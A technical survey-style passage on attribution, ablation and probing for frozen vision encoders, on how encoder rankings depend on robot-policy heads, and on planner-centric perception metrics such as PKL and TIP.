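where H contains the second derivatives of the output, which describe how the gradient itself changes. For the planner, the second term is −δₐδ_b, or −1 when both cues disappear. The corrected estimate is exactly right, because p contains no higher-order terms.

In tests on language models, Zhang and Wang found that most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded to a replacement, rather than from the nonlinearity of the replaced component. When an engineer patches h, the rest of the network is the head, so the estimate's accuracy depends on the head. Across 14 combinations of model and task, Zhang and Wang found that plain attribution patching's average error on the five components with the largest true effects was between 7 and 69 per cent of the full range of effects.

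The correction usually helped, especially when δ was divided into several smaller steps. For one task in Llama-3.1-8B, the error fell from 19.8 to 8.4 per cent with a single step and to 3.5 per cent with five. In a smaller model, Pythia-410M, a single step raised the error from 22.3 to 47.5 per cent because the replacement was too large for the approximation. Five steps reduced it to 18.0 per cent. Integrated gradients were about as accurate as the five-step correction in most of the smaller models, but would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task for models with eight billion parameters or more.

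Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|), which compares the second term with the first. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the estimates it flagged were that wrong. In GPT-2, the score flagged a component that ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching.

Kramár and colleagues identify two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components. One is saturation, especially in attention, the operation that determines how much each token in a transformer contributes to another. The other is cancellation. A component may raise the output directly and lower it through later layers, so a small error in one estimate can make the total look close to zero. They reduce the first problem by recalculating the attention weights exactly, and the second by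 blocking the gradient through one layer at a time. They still recommend using the estimates only to decide which components to test first by activation patching.

### Linear heads and the features of DINOv2

For a linear head, these difficulties disappear. Suppose a sparse autoencoder describes the representation as h = zD, where z contains the feature activations and each row of D is one feature's direction. With h written as a row, a linear head with weights W has the output

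y = hWᵀ = zDWᵀ = zW′, where W′ = DWᵀ.

Feature i therefore adds exactly zᵢW′ᵢⱼ to output j. The gradient is the same everywhere, so it makes no difference which path one takes or in what order the features arrive. With zero as the baseline, gradient times input, integrated gradients, Shapley values and ablation all give the same score. Averaged over a dataset, the feature's importance is

E[zᵢ] × W′ᵢⱼ,

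its mean activation times its weight in DWᵀ.

Fel and colleagues used this formula to rank the 32,000 features of DINOv2 by their importance to linear heads that classify images, divide them into regions (segmentation) or estimate depth. Classification used a wide range of features, while segmentation and depth estimation each used a smaller, more compact set. Within each task, the 100 most important features pointed in more similar directions than randomly chosen ones.

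In classification, one of the three most important features for classes such as rabbit, fox and cat was active almost everywhere in the image except on the animal, and became inactive when the animal was removed. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" features. They may help because the classifier uses an average over all patches, so evidence for a rabbit can come from patches that don't show it. In segmentation, the 50 most important features all followed the outlines of objects.

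To study depth, the researchers weakened particular cues in images, for example by blurring away shadows or distorting perspective, and recorded how the features' activations changed. They used these changes to identify the three groups of features, for shadows, perspective lines and changes in texture, though many features responded to several cues.

These rankings are good evidence that different linear heads rely on different features of the same encoder. But they apply only to the reconstruction zD, which accounts for a little over 88 per cent of the variance in h, and a head may also use some of the remaining variance. Averaging over images can also hide a feature that is rare but decisive. A feature with a weight of 5 and an activation of 10 in 1 per cent of images adds 50 to the score in those images, but its importance, averaged over all images, is only 0.5.

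Exact scores for a linear output also don't fully explain the decision based on it. The original toy planner brakes when a + b is at least 1. In the scene (1, 1, 1), a and b each add 1 to the sum, but removing just one of them doesn't change the decision. Similarly, a feature that adds the same amount to every class's score never affects which class scores highest, however large that amount is.

The study doesn't show which features a nonlinear head would use. In a linear head, one feature's effect on the output can't depend on another feature, so a shadow can't matter only when no outline is visible. A robot policy or a language model can use such interactions, and it may rely on features that none of the three linear heads uses.

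### Attribution without a head

Without a head, the researcher has to supply the single number that attribution divides. For Crabbé and van der Schaar, it is the inner product

gₓ(x̃) = ⟨E(x), E(x̃)⟩,

where x is the image to explain and x̃ is its varied copy. This is the same as a linear head whose weights are the image's own representation. If the underlying method satisfies completeness, the pixels' scores add up to the squared length of E(x), minus a constant for the baseline.

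The image's own representation thus replaces the head, so a coordinate with a large value in h gets a large weight, whether or not any real head would use it. If we apply this to the toy car's features instead of pixels, the scene (1, 1, 1) has the score ã + b̃ + c̃, so shape, shadow and colour each get 1, whereas attribution through the planner would give colour 0.

The scores also depend on the encoder's coordinates. In the coordinates u = a + b and v = a − b, the scene becomes (2, 0, 1) and the score becomes 2ũ + c̃, which equals 2ã + 2b̃ + c̃. The car drives exactly as before, but shape and shadow now count twice as much as colour.

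Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, object that similarity to the image itself often has no clear meaning. A pixel may get a high score because it distinguishes a dog from other dogs, from cats or merely from noise. They let the user choose two sets of images, a corpus C and a foil F, and explain the difference

γ(x) = average similarity to C − average similarity to F,

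where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two representations. An engineer can then find out which parts of an X-ray make it resemble abnormal X-rays rather than normal ones.

The choice of corpus and foil now replaces the head. Lin and colleagues prove that γ equals the inner product of the image's normalised representation with a fixed direction, which points towards the corpus and away from the foil. For the toy car, suppose the corpus contains red obstacles and the foil contains obstacles of other colours, all with shadows. The direction is then about (−0.13, −0.13, 0.58). Colour gets by far the largest weight because of the engineer's choice of foil, so the weight gives no information about the planner.

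Lin and colleagues tested the method by restoring a blurred image's pixels in order of importance and recording how quickly a classifier became confident of the corpus's class. With integrated gradients on X-rays, the area under the curve of confidence against pixels restored was 0.807 for their method and 0.631 for similarity to the image itself. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, their method did slightly worse, at 0.386 against 0.403. Although the attributions were made without a head, the test used a classifier. The results therefore show how well the scores fit that classifier, and another head might favour other pixels.

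### From a feature back to the image

Once an engineer knows that a feature matters to a head, the next step is to find out what in the image activates it. Looking at the patches where the feature is most active, as researchers often do, can mislead. For example, the activation maps of the Elsewhere features highlight the background, but when Fel and colleagues masked random parts of the image, using 8,000 runs per explanation, they found that the animal had the greatest effect on the activation. In a later summary, they note that this is a general risk in transformers, which carry information between distant patches.

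Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a method they call causal feature explanation in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*. The output they explain is one feature's activation at one patch, instead of a head's output. They use attribution to trace this activation back through the autoencoder and the encoder to the image, which gives each image patch a score for how much it contributed.

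One study applied the method to the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. In one image, a feature labelled "Despair" was most active at a patch of floor in the background, so an engineer who looked only at the activation map might have labelled the feature "floor". Attribution traced the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature responded only when spilled pills appeared together with a frowning face.

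To check the scores, Han and colleagues started with a blank image and added patches in order of importance. The feature's activation recovered faster when they ranked patches by attribution score than when they ranked them by how active the feature had been at each patch. The best attribution method they compared passes relevance back through a transformer's attention layers, and it outperformed integrated gradients and plain gradients. However, a mostly blank image is unlike a photograph, so the test has the same weakness as an ablation with unusual values.

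Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features at each layer by hand. Mismatches between where a feature was active and what drove it were rare in the early layers but affected about 14 per cent of features at layer 22. The judgements were subjective and the sample was small, but the trend is plausible because each layer of attention mixes in more information from other parts of the image. Features from the last layers, which most heads read, are therefore the riskiest to label from activation maps.

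### When the methods disagree

Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace many such disagreements to differences in baselines, paths and definitions of absence, so a disagreement doesn't necessarily mean someone made a mistake. But some methods fail a basic control, which is that the explanation should change when the network's weights are randomised. Guided backpropagation, for example, produces much the same map afterwards. An engineer can run this test by randomising only the head. If the attribution scores stay the same, they can't explain what the trained head does.

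The disagreement matters more when an estimate conflicts with a direct intervention. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, October 2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching in two robot policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. In both policies, a vision-language model processes the camera images and the instruction, and a separate module generates the movements. Wulff and Cangelosi changed the instructions, for example by replacing "left" with "right", and patched activations at individual layers of the movement module. They used 10,000 recorded steps from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks.

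The effects estimated by attribution patching and those measured by activation patching had a correlation of 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 for π0.5, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two methods disagreed most on words for directions, where attribution patching predicted a positive effect on π0.5's error and activation patching found a negative one. Leaving these words out raised the correlation only to 0.097. An engineer who had checked attribution patching on GR00T N1.7 and then trusted it on π0.5 would have drawn the wrong conclusions about which layers mattered.

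The study also compared the movement module's activations before and after each change of wording. In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction in the instruction had some of the largest effects on the output but changed the overall pattern of activations comparatively little. A small change in a representation can therefore greatly change the output of the layers that use it. Wulff and Cangelosi varied only the instructions, not the images, and compared the movements with recorded demonstrations. Their results therefore show that the words affected the robot's output, but not that the policies understood them.

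Exact interventions aren't always the best way to find a whole mechanism. Mueller and colleagues used several methods to select the connections in a language model that perform a task, then measured how far the selected parts departed from the full model's behaviour (0 is best). For one task in Qwen-2.5, exact patching of single connections scored 0.49, attribution patching 0.15, and attribution patching with integrated gradients 0.02. In GPT-2, exact patching was slightly ahead, at 0.02 against 0.03 for the other two. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have done worse partly because it needed so much compute that they had to use fewer examples.

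### Which method to use first

Probing, ablation and attribution have different blind spots, so it helps to use them together.

| | Probing | Ablation | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Can a given kind of reader recover a property from h? | Does this head's output change without the feature? | How much does each feature contribute to this output, relative to a baseline? |
| What must be available | h and labelled examples; no head | h, the head and a replacement value | h, the head, a baseline and usually gradients |
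| Cost | Training one small model per property | One run of the head per feature or group, for each image | From one backward pass to 2ⁿ runs of the head |
| Typical false positive | A property the head ignores | A feature whose replacement value disrupts the head | A feature that only correlates with one the head uses |
| Typical false negative | Information in a form or place the probe can't read | A feature with a backup | A feature whose effect has levelled off or cancels out |

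For a linear head, the engineer should first calculate the exact contributions, then use ablation to see which ones affect the decision. For any other head, the engineer should start with a probe if the question is about a named property, such as the bolt's position, because no head can use information that h doesn't contain. But the engineer shouldn't use probes to choose which features to ablate, because a head may depend on a feature that nobody has managed to name, as the direction head of the neutrino model did.

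To find such features, the engineer can run attribution on many images, preferably with more than one baseline, and rank the features by the size of their scores. The engineer can then ablate or patch the top-ranked features, singly and in groups. For a new head, it also helps to compare the estimated and measured effects on a small sample before relying on the ranking, since the shortcut worked for one robot policy and failed for the other.

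The lowest-ranked features also need checking. Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random groups of them. If the output changes noticeably, the ranking has missed something important, and the engineer can divide the group to find it. The features that pass these tests are the ones worth tracing back to the image, and it is safer to name them only after tracing them.

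## Checking whether a verdict holds for other heads

A verdict from ablation or attribution applies to one head. A company choosing an encoder for its robots usually wants a broader answer, such as which encoder is best or which features matter most, and it may not have built the policy yet. A feature's importance can differ between heads. Only one of the neutrino model's two heads relied on the bright-clean feature, and linear heads for different tasks use different features of DINOv2. The best evidence on how far such differences extend comes from robot learning, where researchers have tested the same frozen encoders with many kinds of policy.

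### Changing how the policy learns

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control, Not All Policy Learning Methods*, tested 14 frozen encoders on 21 simulated manipulation tasks. They trained policies on each encoder in three ways. In behaviour cloning, the policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions and learns from rewards that the simulator supplies. The third method also works by trial and error, but it calculates the reward from the encoder's own vectors. In its simplest form, the reward at time t is

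rₜ = −‖E(xₜ) − E(x_goal)‖²,

where xₜ is the robot's current image and x_goal is the last image of an expert's demonstration. Hu and colleagues used a more elaborate distance that compares whole sequences of images. With this method, the encoder serves two heads at once, the policy and the reward calculation.

R3M, an encoder pretrained on videos of people for use in robotics, was the best of the 14 under behaviour cloning but the second worst with visual rewards, where it succeeded about 25 per cent of the time. MAE's success rate with visual rewards was close to zero.

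The two methods seem to depend on different properties of h. A policy trained by behaviour cloning can learn to ignore irrelevant coordinates of h, but visual rewards use a fixed distance that includes them all. On five tasks in a simulated kitchen, Hu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the simulator's state, such as object positions and joint angles. The probe's error had a correlation of −0.78 with success under behaviour cloning. Success with visual rewards instead correlated with how well an encoder classifies photographs by their nearest neighbours (0.91 among encoders pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs). MAE classified only 27.4 per cent of photographs correctly this way.

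The reinforcement-learning results are much weaker evidence that rankings depend on the head. CLIP did extremely well in the Meta-World simulator but was the worst encoder in another simulator, Robosuite. However, when the researchers repeated the Meta-World runs with new random seeds, R3M's success rate changed by about 25 percentage points. Noise that large could change the rankings by itself. The main evidence for dependence is therefore the contrast between behaviour cloning and visual rewards.

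### Changing only the policy's architecture

*Patch Policy* (2026) reports the opposite result. It compares five frozen encoders under two transformer policies and finds their ranking on each task "remarkably consistent". One policy, VQ-BeT, selects a movement from a learned set of typical ones and adjusts it. The other, Diffusion Policy, starts from random noise and refines it into a movement. The table gives the average number of blocks, out of two, that the robot placed correctly on two of the four simulated tasks.

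| Encoder | BlockPush, VQ-BeT | BlockPush, Diffusion Policy | Cube, VQ-BeT | Cube, Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebSSL | 1.68 | 1.65 | 1.68 | 1.73 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1.46 | 1.60 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| DINOv2 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.24 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.99 | 1.43 | 1.17 | 1.23 |
| DINOv3 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 0.96 | 1.17 |

On Cube, the order was the same for both policies. On BlockPush, DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 changed places, but DINOv2's lead with VQ-BeT was smaller than the standard deviation of its score over three runs (0.23), so the reversal is uncertain. The ranking depended more on the task than on the policy. DINOv2 was third or fourth on Cube and BlockPush, but first or joint first on the other two tasks with both policies.

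The two studies don't contradict each other, because they changed different things. Both heads in *Patch Policy* learn by behaviour cloning from the same demonstrations and read the same patch tokens. Hu and colleagues changed the learning method, which also changed how training used distances in h. *Patch Policy* suggests that the representation's quality limits performance independently of the action head, but two heads that learn in such similar ways are weak evidence for such a general claim. It is reasonable to expect a ranking to hold when one imitation policy replaces another, but switching to a planner that compares vectors by distance requires a new test.

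A different head can also change how well an encoder performs without changing its rank among encoders. In three tests of policies under changed visual appearance, *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) reports that frozen DINOv2 features gave success rates of 0.72, 0.65 and 0.66 with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. With TD-MPC2, which learns a predictive model and plans with it, the same features gave 0.88, 0.82 and 0.80. The paper notes that the two systems also differ in trainable size, so planning may not explain the gain.

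Sometimes encoders perform so similarly that there is barely a ranking to preserve. When *ViBe* (2026) tested three pretrained encoders on a humanoid robot that had to turn a cube, their success rates had a standard deviation of only 2.8 per cent. All three did better than a network trained from scratch.

### Changing which tokens the head receives

The choice of tokens can matter more than the choice of policy. With VQ-BeT on Cube, WebSSL scored 1.68 when the policy received every patch token and 0.25 when it received their average. On LIBERO Goal, a set of ten tasks in one simulated scene, the average did slightly better, with 97 per cent success against 94 per cent for the patch tokens. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) replaced the patch tokens with their average for DINOv2 and DINOv3 on 12 tasks, and success fell in 23 of the 24 combinations of encoder and task.

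But more tokens aren't always better. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a small policy called CoRP. Its resampler, a trainable module between the encoder and the action generator, condenses the 256 patch tokens from each camera into 48. CoRP succeeded in 97.0 per cent of trials on the full LIBERO benchmark, whose 40 tasks include those of LIBERO Goal, but in 83.2 per cent when the action generator received all the tokens. In *Patch Policy*, however, condensing DINOv2's 256 tokens to 64 lowered the score on a block-pushing task from 0.69 to 0.52.

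The difference probably arises because CoRP's resampler uses the instruction to decide what to keep, while the module in *Patch Policy* reduces the spatial resolution without using the instruction. Most of CoRP's advantage came from LIBERO Goal, where the scene is always the same and only the instruction identifies the task.

Some comparisons choose the tokens separately for each encoder. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026), for example, uses whichever tokens make each encoder's policy perform best. This is fair to the encoders, but the resulting ranking may not hold for a head that accepts only one vector per image.

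### Predicting success without training the policy

Training a policy for every encoder takes a lot of computation, so researchers look for a score that predicts the result. If one score worked for every head, they could reasonably call an encoder good without naming the head.

Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor Alignment*, propose a score that requires no training. For each of several thousand recorded robot episodes, they find the k other episodes with the most similar representations and the k with the most similar arm movements. If these sets are Nₛ(i) and Nₘ(i) for episode i, their average overlap over N episodes is

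m = (1/Nk) × Σᵢ |Nₛ(i) ∩ Nₘ(i)|.

The researchers use k = 10 and report a centred, normalised variant of this overlap.

They then calculated the score for the 14 encoders that Hu and colleagues had tested. Its correlation with success was 0.774 for visual rewards and 0.677 for behaviour cloning with the fewest demonstrations, usually one per task. With the most demonstrations, the correlation for behaviour cloning fell to 0.236. For reinforcement learning it was between −0.193 and −0.002, which is unsurprising given how noisy those success rates were.

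Xie and colleagues interpret the fall to 0.236 as a sign that more demonstrations let a policy compensate for a weaker representation. This is plausible, but 14 encoders are too few to establish it. The usual formula gives 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 0.23 to 0.89 for the fewest demonstrations and −0.34 to 0.68 for the most. Using the score also means assuming a particular kind of head, because it averages an image's tokens and compares the averages by angle. That may be why it worked best for visual rewards, which also depend on distances between representations.

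*Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues, 2026) instead tests how well linear layers can recover the simulator's state from an encoder's features. For each object, one layer takes the average of the features inside the object's bounding box and predicts its position, orientation, shape and material. Another takes the average over the whole image and predicts the lighting, the robot's joint angles and the position of its gripper. The researchers rescale the results for each property so that the worst encoder gets 0 and the best gets 1, then average them.

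Across nine encoders, the state score correlated with policy success at between 0.69 and 0.87 in each of four simulated environments. The correlation for ImageNet accuracy ranged from −0.66 to 0.59. Computing the state score for a small encoder took about four minutes, compared with about 30 hours to train and test its policy. The relationship between state score and policy success also held when Dong and colleagues replaced their diffusion policy with a three-layer network, which fits the stability that *Patch Policy* found among imitation policies.

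They still found no encoder that was best in every environment. R3M did well in the environments that imitate real robot footage, while encoders pretrained on ImageNet did better in Meta-World, whose images look like cartoons. An engineer therefore has to recompute the score for each environment, and it can still be misleading. In one environment, the score was too high for MAE, which was good at predicting properties that had little to do with success there.

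A correlation across encoders between how well a linear layer recovers the state and how often the policy succeeds doesn't show that the policy uses that state information, since better encoders may simply be better at both. Dong and colleagues' training experiment gives somewhat stronger evidence. They fine-tuned five encoders to predict the state while learning to act, and all five did better than with ordinary fine-tuning. CLIP's success rate, for example, rose from 76.5 to 80.1 per cent.

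### What freezing costs

Fine-tuning an encoder with its policy can also reorder a ranking. Among three encoders that Dong and colleagues tested in Meta-World, CLIP was the worst when frozen and the best after fine-tuning:

| Encoder | Success when frozen | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer trained on labelled ImageNet photographs | 65.0% | 68.3% |
| MAE | 62.6% | 64.8% |
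| CLIP | 56.2% | 76.5% |

The effect varies between benchmarks. For the five encoders in *HIVE-Bench*, the rank correlation between frozen and fine-tuned success was 0.70 on one benchmark and 1.00 on another. A ranking of fine-tuned encoders measures how good they are as starting points, rather than how useful their frozen outputs are.

Chen and colleagues found that CoRP reached 97.0 per cent success on LIBERO when they fine-tuned DINOv2 with the rest of the policy, but only 77.2 per cent when they froze it. A randomly initialised encoder of the same architecture, trained end to end with the policy, reached 78.1 per cent.

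The last two figures compare a frozen DINOv2 with a random encoder that was trained on the demonstrations, so they don't show that DINOv2's features are no better than random ones. Measuring what pretraining contributed to the frozen features would require freezing the random encoder too.

Chen and colleagues' probe results don't establish whether the frozen policy failed because DINOv2's output lacked the necessary information or because the rest of the policy couldn't extract it. They trained a probe to predict the robot's next actions, found that freezing lowered its R² from 0.81 to 0.24, and concluded that frozen features retain much less detail relevant to action. But the probe reads the resampler's 48 tokens per camera rather than DINOv2's 256, so the resampler may have discarded details that DINOv2's output contained. The probe's score is also a poor guide to the policy's success here,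 because the random encoder scored 0.59 and its policy did only about as well as the frozen one.

*Patch Policy* gives good reason to think that DINOv2's output contained much of the information. It also froze a DINOv2 of the same size, but passed all the patch tokens to the policy. Success on LIBERO Goal was 96 per cent with VQ-BeT and 98 per cent with Diffusion Policy. The comparison isn't exact, because these policies had to learn only ten tasks and received only visual inputs, while CoRP learned all 40 tasks and read instructions in words. It also doesn't show what DINOv2's output contains about the other 30 tasks. For LIBERO Goal, though, it seems more likely that CoRP failed to extract the information than that DINOv2 had discarded it. A probe on all 256 tokens or a frozen version of CoRP with a larger resampler would test this more directly.

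Xie and colleagues found a similar drop in performance in a robot policy built on a vision-language model, where freezing the vision encoder reduced success by 40 per cent. But fine-tuning can also hurt performance. In *Latent RL Priors for Data-Efficient Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), small updates to the image encoder improved success and larger ones reduced it, especially with only 500 demonstrations. *Kepler-Encoder-v0.1* (2026) fine-tuned an encoder on robot video without using the policy's objective, and probes then recovered the robot's state less accurately than from the frozen original. So the effect of freezing an encoder depends on how it would otherwise be trained, including the objective, learning rate and amount of data.

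### Reporting importance over several heads

Any feature whose value varies is important to some possible heads and unimportant to others, since one head could output only that value and another could not use it at all. An analyst who makes a claim about several heads therefore has to specify which ones.

Let Iₖ(f) be the importance of feature f to head k, such as the number of percentage points of accuracy the head loses when the analyst ablates f. There are three simple ways to report the results for K heads:

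- a profile, which lists every value: I₁(f), …, I_K(f);
- an average, Σₖ wₖIₖ(f), with declared weights wₖ that add up to 1;
- the worst case, maxₖ Iₖ(f), which is the greatest loss for any head in the set.

Suppose a car's encoder has one feature for outlines and one for colour, and three heads read its output. Ablating each feature reduces their accuracy by the following numbers of percentage points:

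| Feature | Planner | Traffic-light reader | Parking assistant | Equal-weight average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Colour | 0 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 30 |

Outlines are more important on average, but colour is more important in the worst case. The profile shows that losing the colour feature would not affect planning or parking, but would often make the car misread traffic lights.

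The average also depends on which heads the analyst includes and how much weight each one gets. Adding a second planner with the same results as the first lowers colour's average to 7.5 but leaves the average for outlines at 12. If the analyst instead gives the traffic-light reader half of the total weight, colour's average rises to 15. An average makes most sense when the weights reflect something real, such as how often the company uses each head.

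Averages and worst cases both require a common scale. For example, an average of the neutrino model's changes in degrees and its changes in log error would be meaningless. One could divide each change by the effect of replacing the whole representation with its average, but the result would then also depend on that replacement. The worst case is also affected by noise, because the largest of many uncertain measurements is usually an overestimate, so the most affected head is worth measuring again on new data.

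The same three options apply to whole encoders, except that the worst case is now an encoder's lowest score. On BlockPush, DINOv2 has a slightly higher average than SigLIP 2 over the two policies (1.225 against 1.21) and a better worst case (1.20 against 0.99). But only the profile shows that SigLIP 2 scores higher with Diffusion Policy, so a company that has already chosen that policy should prefer SigLIP 2 for this task. DINOv2 scored higher than DINOv3 with both policies, so it has the higher weighted average under any positive weights.

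A company that knows which head it will use needs only that head's entry in the profile, but one that must choose an encoder before deciding how its robots will learn has more reason to consider each encoder's worst result across heads. In Hu and colleagues' tests, that would favour VICRegL over R3M. VICRegL, which was pretrained only on ImageNet, did almost as well as R3M under behaviour cloning and was among the encoders that did well with visual rewards.

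## Measuring what perception contributes to a planner or robot policy

After choosing an encoder and a head, a company still needs to know how much the finished system depends on what it sees. It can test this by changing what the planner or policy receives and measuring how the movements of the car or robot change. This is more informative than an accuracy score for perception, which may count a missed parked car far away the same as a missed car braking just ahead. It is also more informative than a success rate for the whole system, because a car or robot can pass some tests while hardly using its cameras.

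### Scoring a detector by its effect on the plan

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, run a driving planner twice on each scene. The first time, it receives the true objects, as human annotators marked them. The second time, it receives the objects that a detector found. Their score, called planning KL-divergence or PKL, measures how much the two plans differ:

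PKL(A) = Σ over Δ of D_KL( p(x_{t+Δ} | o*) ‖ p(x_{t+Δ} | A(s)) ).

Here A is the detector, s the sensor readings up to time t, and o* the true objects. The planner outputs p(x_{t+Δ} | ·), a probability for each place where the car could be Δ seconds later, and the sum covers about four seconds. The KL divergence between two distributions P and Q is

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ/Qᵢ).

It is 0 if they are identical, and it is large if Q gives little probability to something that P considers likely.

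Suppose a pedestrian is crossing the road and a car is parked at the kerb. To keep the arithmetic short, let the planner choose only between braking and driving on, at a single future moment. With all the true objects, it gives braking a probability of 0.9 and driving on 0.1. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the probabilities become 0.5 and 0.5. If it misses the parked car instead, they become 0.88 and 0.12. The scores, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), are

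- missed pedestrian: 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37;
- missed parked car: 0.9 ln(0.9/0.88) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.12) ≈ 0.002.

Each error is one missed object, but the first score is more than 180 times as large as the second. The toy car's planner ignores colour, so an error in an object's colour would score exactly 0.

The planner in PKL is a neural network trained to predict where human drivers went. Its training data came from nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 annotated 20-second drives in Boston and Singapore. During training, the planner received the true objects rather than a detector's output. The main detector in the study, MEGVII, was already trained, and its weights stayed fixed.

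In one experiment, Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles from each scene. The PKL penalty was larger when the vehicles were close or fast, while the benchmark's detection score, NDS, hardly changed. MEGVII's worst error according to PKL was a phantom vehicle directly ahead, which made the planner predict a stop. Several phantom pedestrians on the pavement mattered little to a car waiting at a traffic light. Philion and colleagues acknowledge that these errors would matter more to a robotaxi looking for its passenger.

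They also showed people two sets of detection errors for the same scene and asked which was more dangerous, using only scenes on which PKL and NDS disagreed. Over 75 scenes and 730 responses, people agreed with PKL 79 per cent of the time and with NDS 21 per cent. Because of how the scenes were chosen, the 79 per cent doesn't measure how often PKL is right in general. Some comments also suggest that respondents misunderstood the task, for example by thinking that the car had already crashed.

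PKL requires a correct version of the perception output, which annotators can supply for a list of objects but not for a frozen encoder's vector of 768 unlabelled numbers. An analyst can still use the same formula to compare the plan from h with the plan from an edited h, which makes it an ablation test with KL divergence as the measure of change. PKL is also open-loop. The planner receives no new observations during the seconds it plans for, so the score can't show whether the car would notice the pedestrian half a second later and still stop in time.

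### When a different plan is not a worse one

PKL measures how much a plan changes, regardless of how much harm the change does. An error that raises the probability of braking for the pedestrian from 0.9 to 0.99 scores about 0.14 nats, over 70 times the score for missing the parked car, even though braking was the right decision.

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, propose a score based on utility instead, which they call TIP. It applies to planners that assign a utility U(s, a) to each action a in each state of the world s and choose the action with the highest expected utility. Let p be the true distribution over states, q the one that perception reports and a* the best action under p. The planner's preference for a* over another action a is

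ξ(q; a*, a) = E_q[U(s, a*)] − E_q[U(s, a)],

and the TIP score is the largest fall in this preference over all the actions the planner considers:

TIP = min over a of [ξ(q; a*, a) − ξ(p; a*, a)].

Li and Yang illustrate this with a car two metres wide and a traffic cone ahead. The cone is actually two to three metres to one side, so driving on has a utility of 0, while an emergency stop has a utility of −5. Perception places the cone within a metre of the car's centre line, where driving on would hit it and have a utility of −10. The utility of driving on relative to stopping therefore falls from 5 to −5, a change of −10, and the car brakes hard unnecessarily.

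Only part of the error in the cone's position affects this decision. Li and Yang treat the perception error as a vector and split it into a planning-critical part, which lies along the difference between the two actions' utilities, and a planning-invariant part, which is perpendicular to that difference. In the example, the planning-critical part accounts for a third of the error's squared length. The planning-invariant part could change in any way that keeps it perpendicular to the utility difference without affecting the choice between driving on and stopping.

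The size of a change in behaviour doesn't reliably indicate the size of the change in cost. A phantom cone may cause a long but harmless detour, while another error causes a tiny swerve into a real cone. If phantom cones appear on both sides, the car may keep to its path, so PKL is close to 0, even though the planner now rates that path as dangerous.

How much an error matters also depends on how the car brakes. Li and Yang consider two cars travelling at 14 metres per second towards a stationary vehicle that perception has missed. One brakes gently for comfort and needs about 30 metres to stop, while the other needs about 20. For the gentler car, TIP rates a missed vehicle 30 metres ahead as the worst case. At 20 or 25 metres, that car would hit the vehicle even if perception detected it, so missing it makes less difference. PKL, by contrast, rates the nearest missed vehicle as the worst.

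Ten human drivers compared 258 pairs of scenarios in which TIP and another score disagreed about which perception error was worse. They sided with TIP over PKL 61 per cent of the time, and over NDS 82 per cent. These results support a utility-based score, but TIP's advantage over PKL is modest, and the panel was small.

Li and Yang evaluated frozen copies of their own object detector from 15 stages of its training. NDS tended to rise throughout, but the two planner-centric scores, TIP and PKL, improved little after the seventh stage. The later gains in accuracy apparently made little difference to the planner.

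Li and Yang warn that all such results depend on the planner. The same perception errors can get different scores with another planner, so scores are comparable only if they come from the same one. An engineer should also verify the planner before using it to judge perception, because a detector that never finds pedestrians would get a perfect score with a planner that ignores them.

### Driving well on a benchmark without cameras

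In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested whether nuScenes, a leading benchmark, requires perception at all. They trained a small network, Ego-MLP, that receives no camera images, only the car's velocity, acceleration and yaw angle and a command such as "turn left". They compared it with UniAD and VAD, two driving systems that combine perception and planning in one network.

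The table gives the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, the rate of collisions with other road users, and the rate at which paths cross the edge of the road, each measured over three seconds.

| System | Distance from human path | Collisions | Road-edge crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
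| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| The same VAD with blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |

On the first two measures, the usual ones, Ego-MLP did about as well as the best camera-based systems. UniAD and VAD matched it only when their planners also received the car's own motion. Li and colleagues then altered the inputs to the released version of VAD without changing its weights. Blanking the images cut its object-detection and road-mapping scores to zero, but moved its planned path only 9 centimetres further from the human driver's on average. Halving the speed it received, with the images intact, raised that average distance from 0.37 to 3.19 metres.

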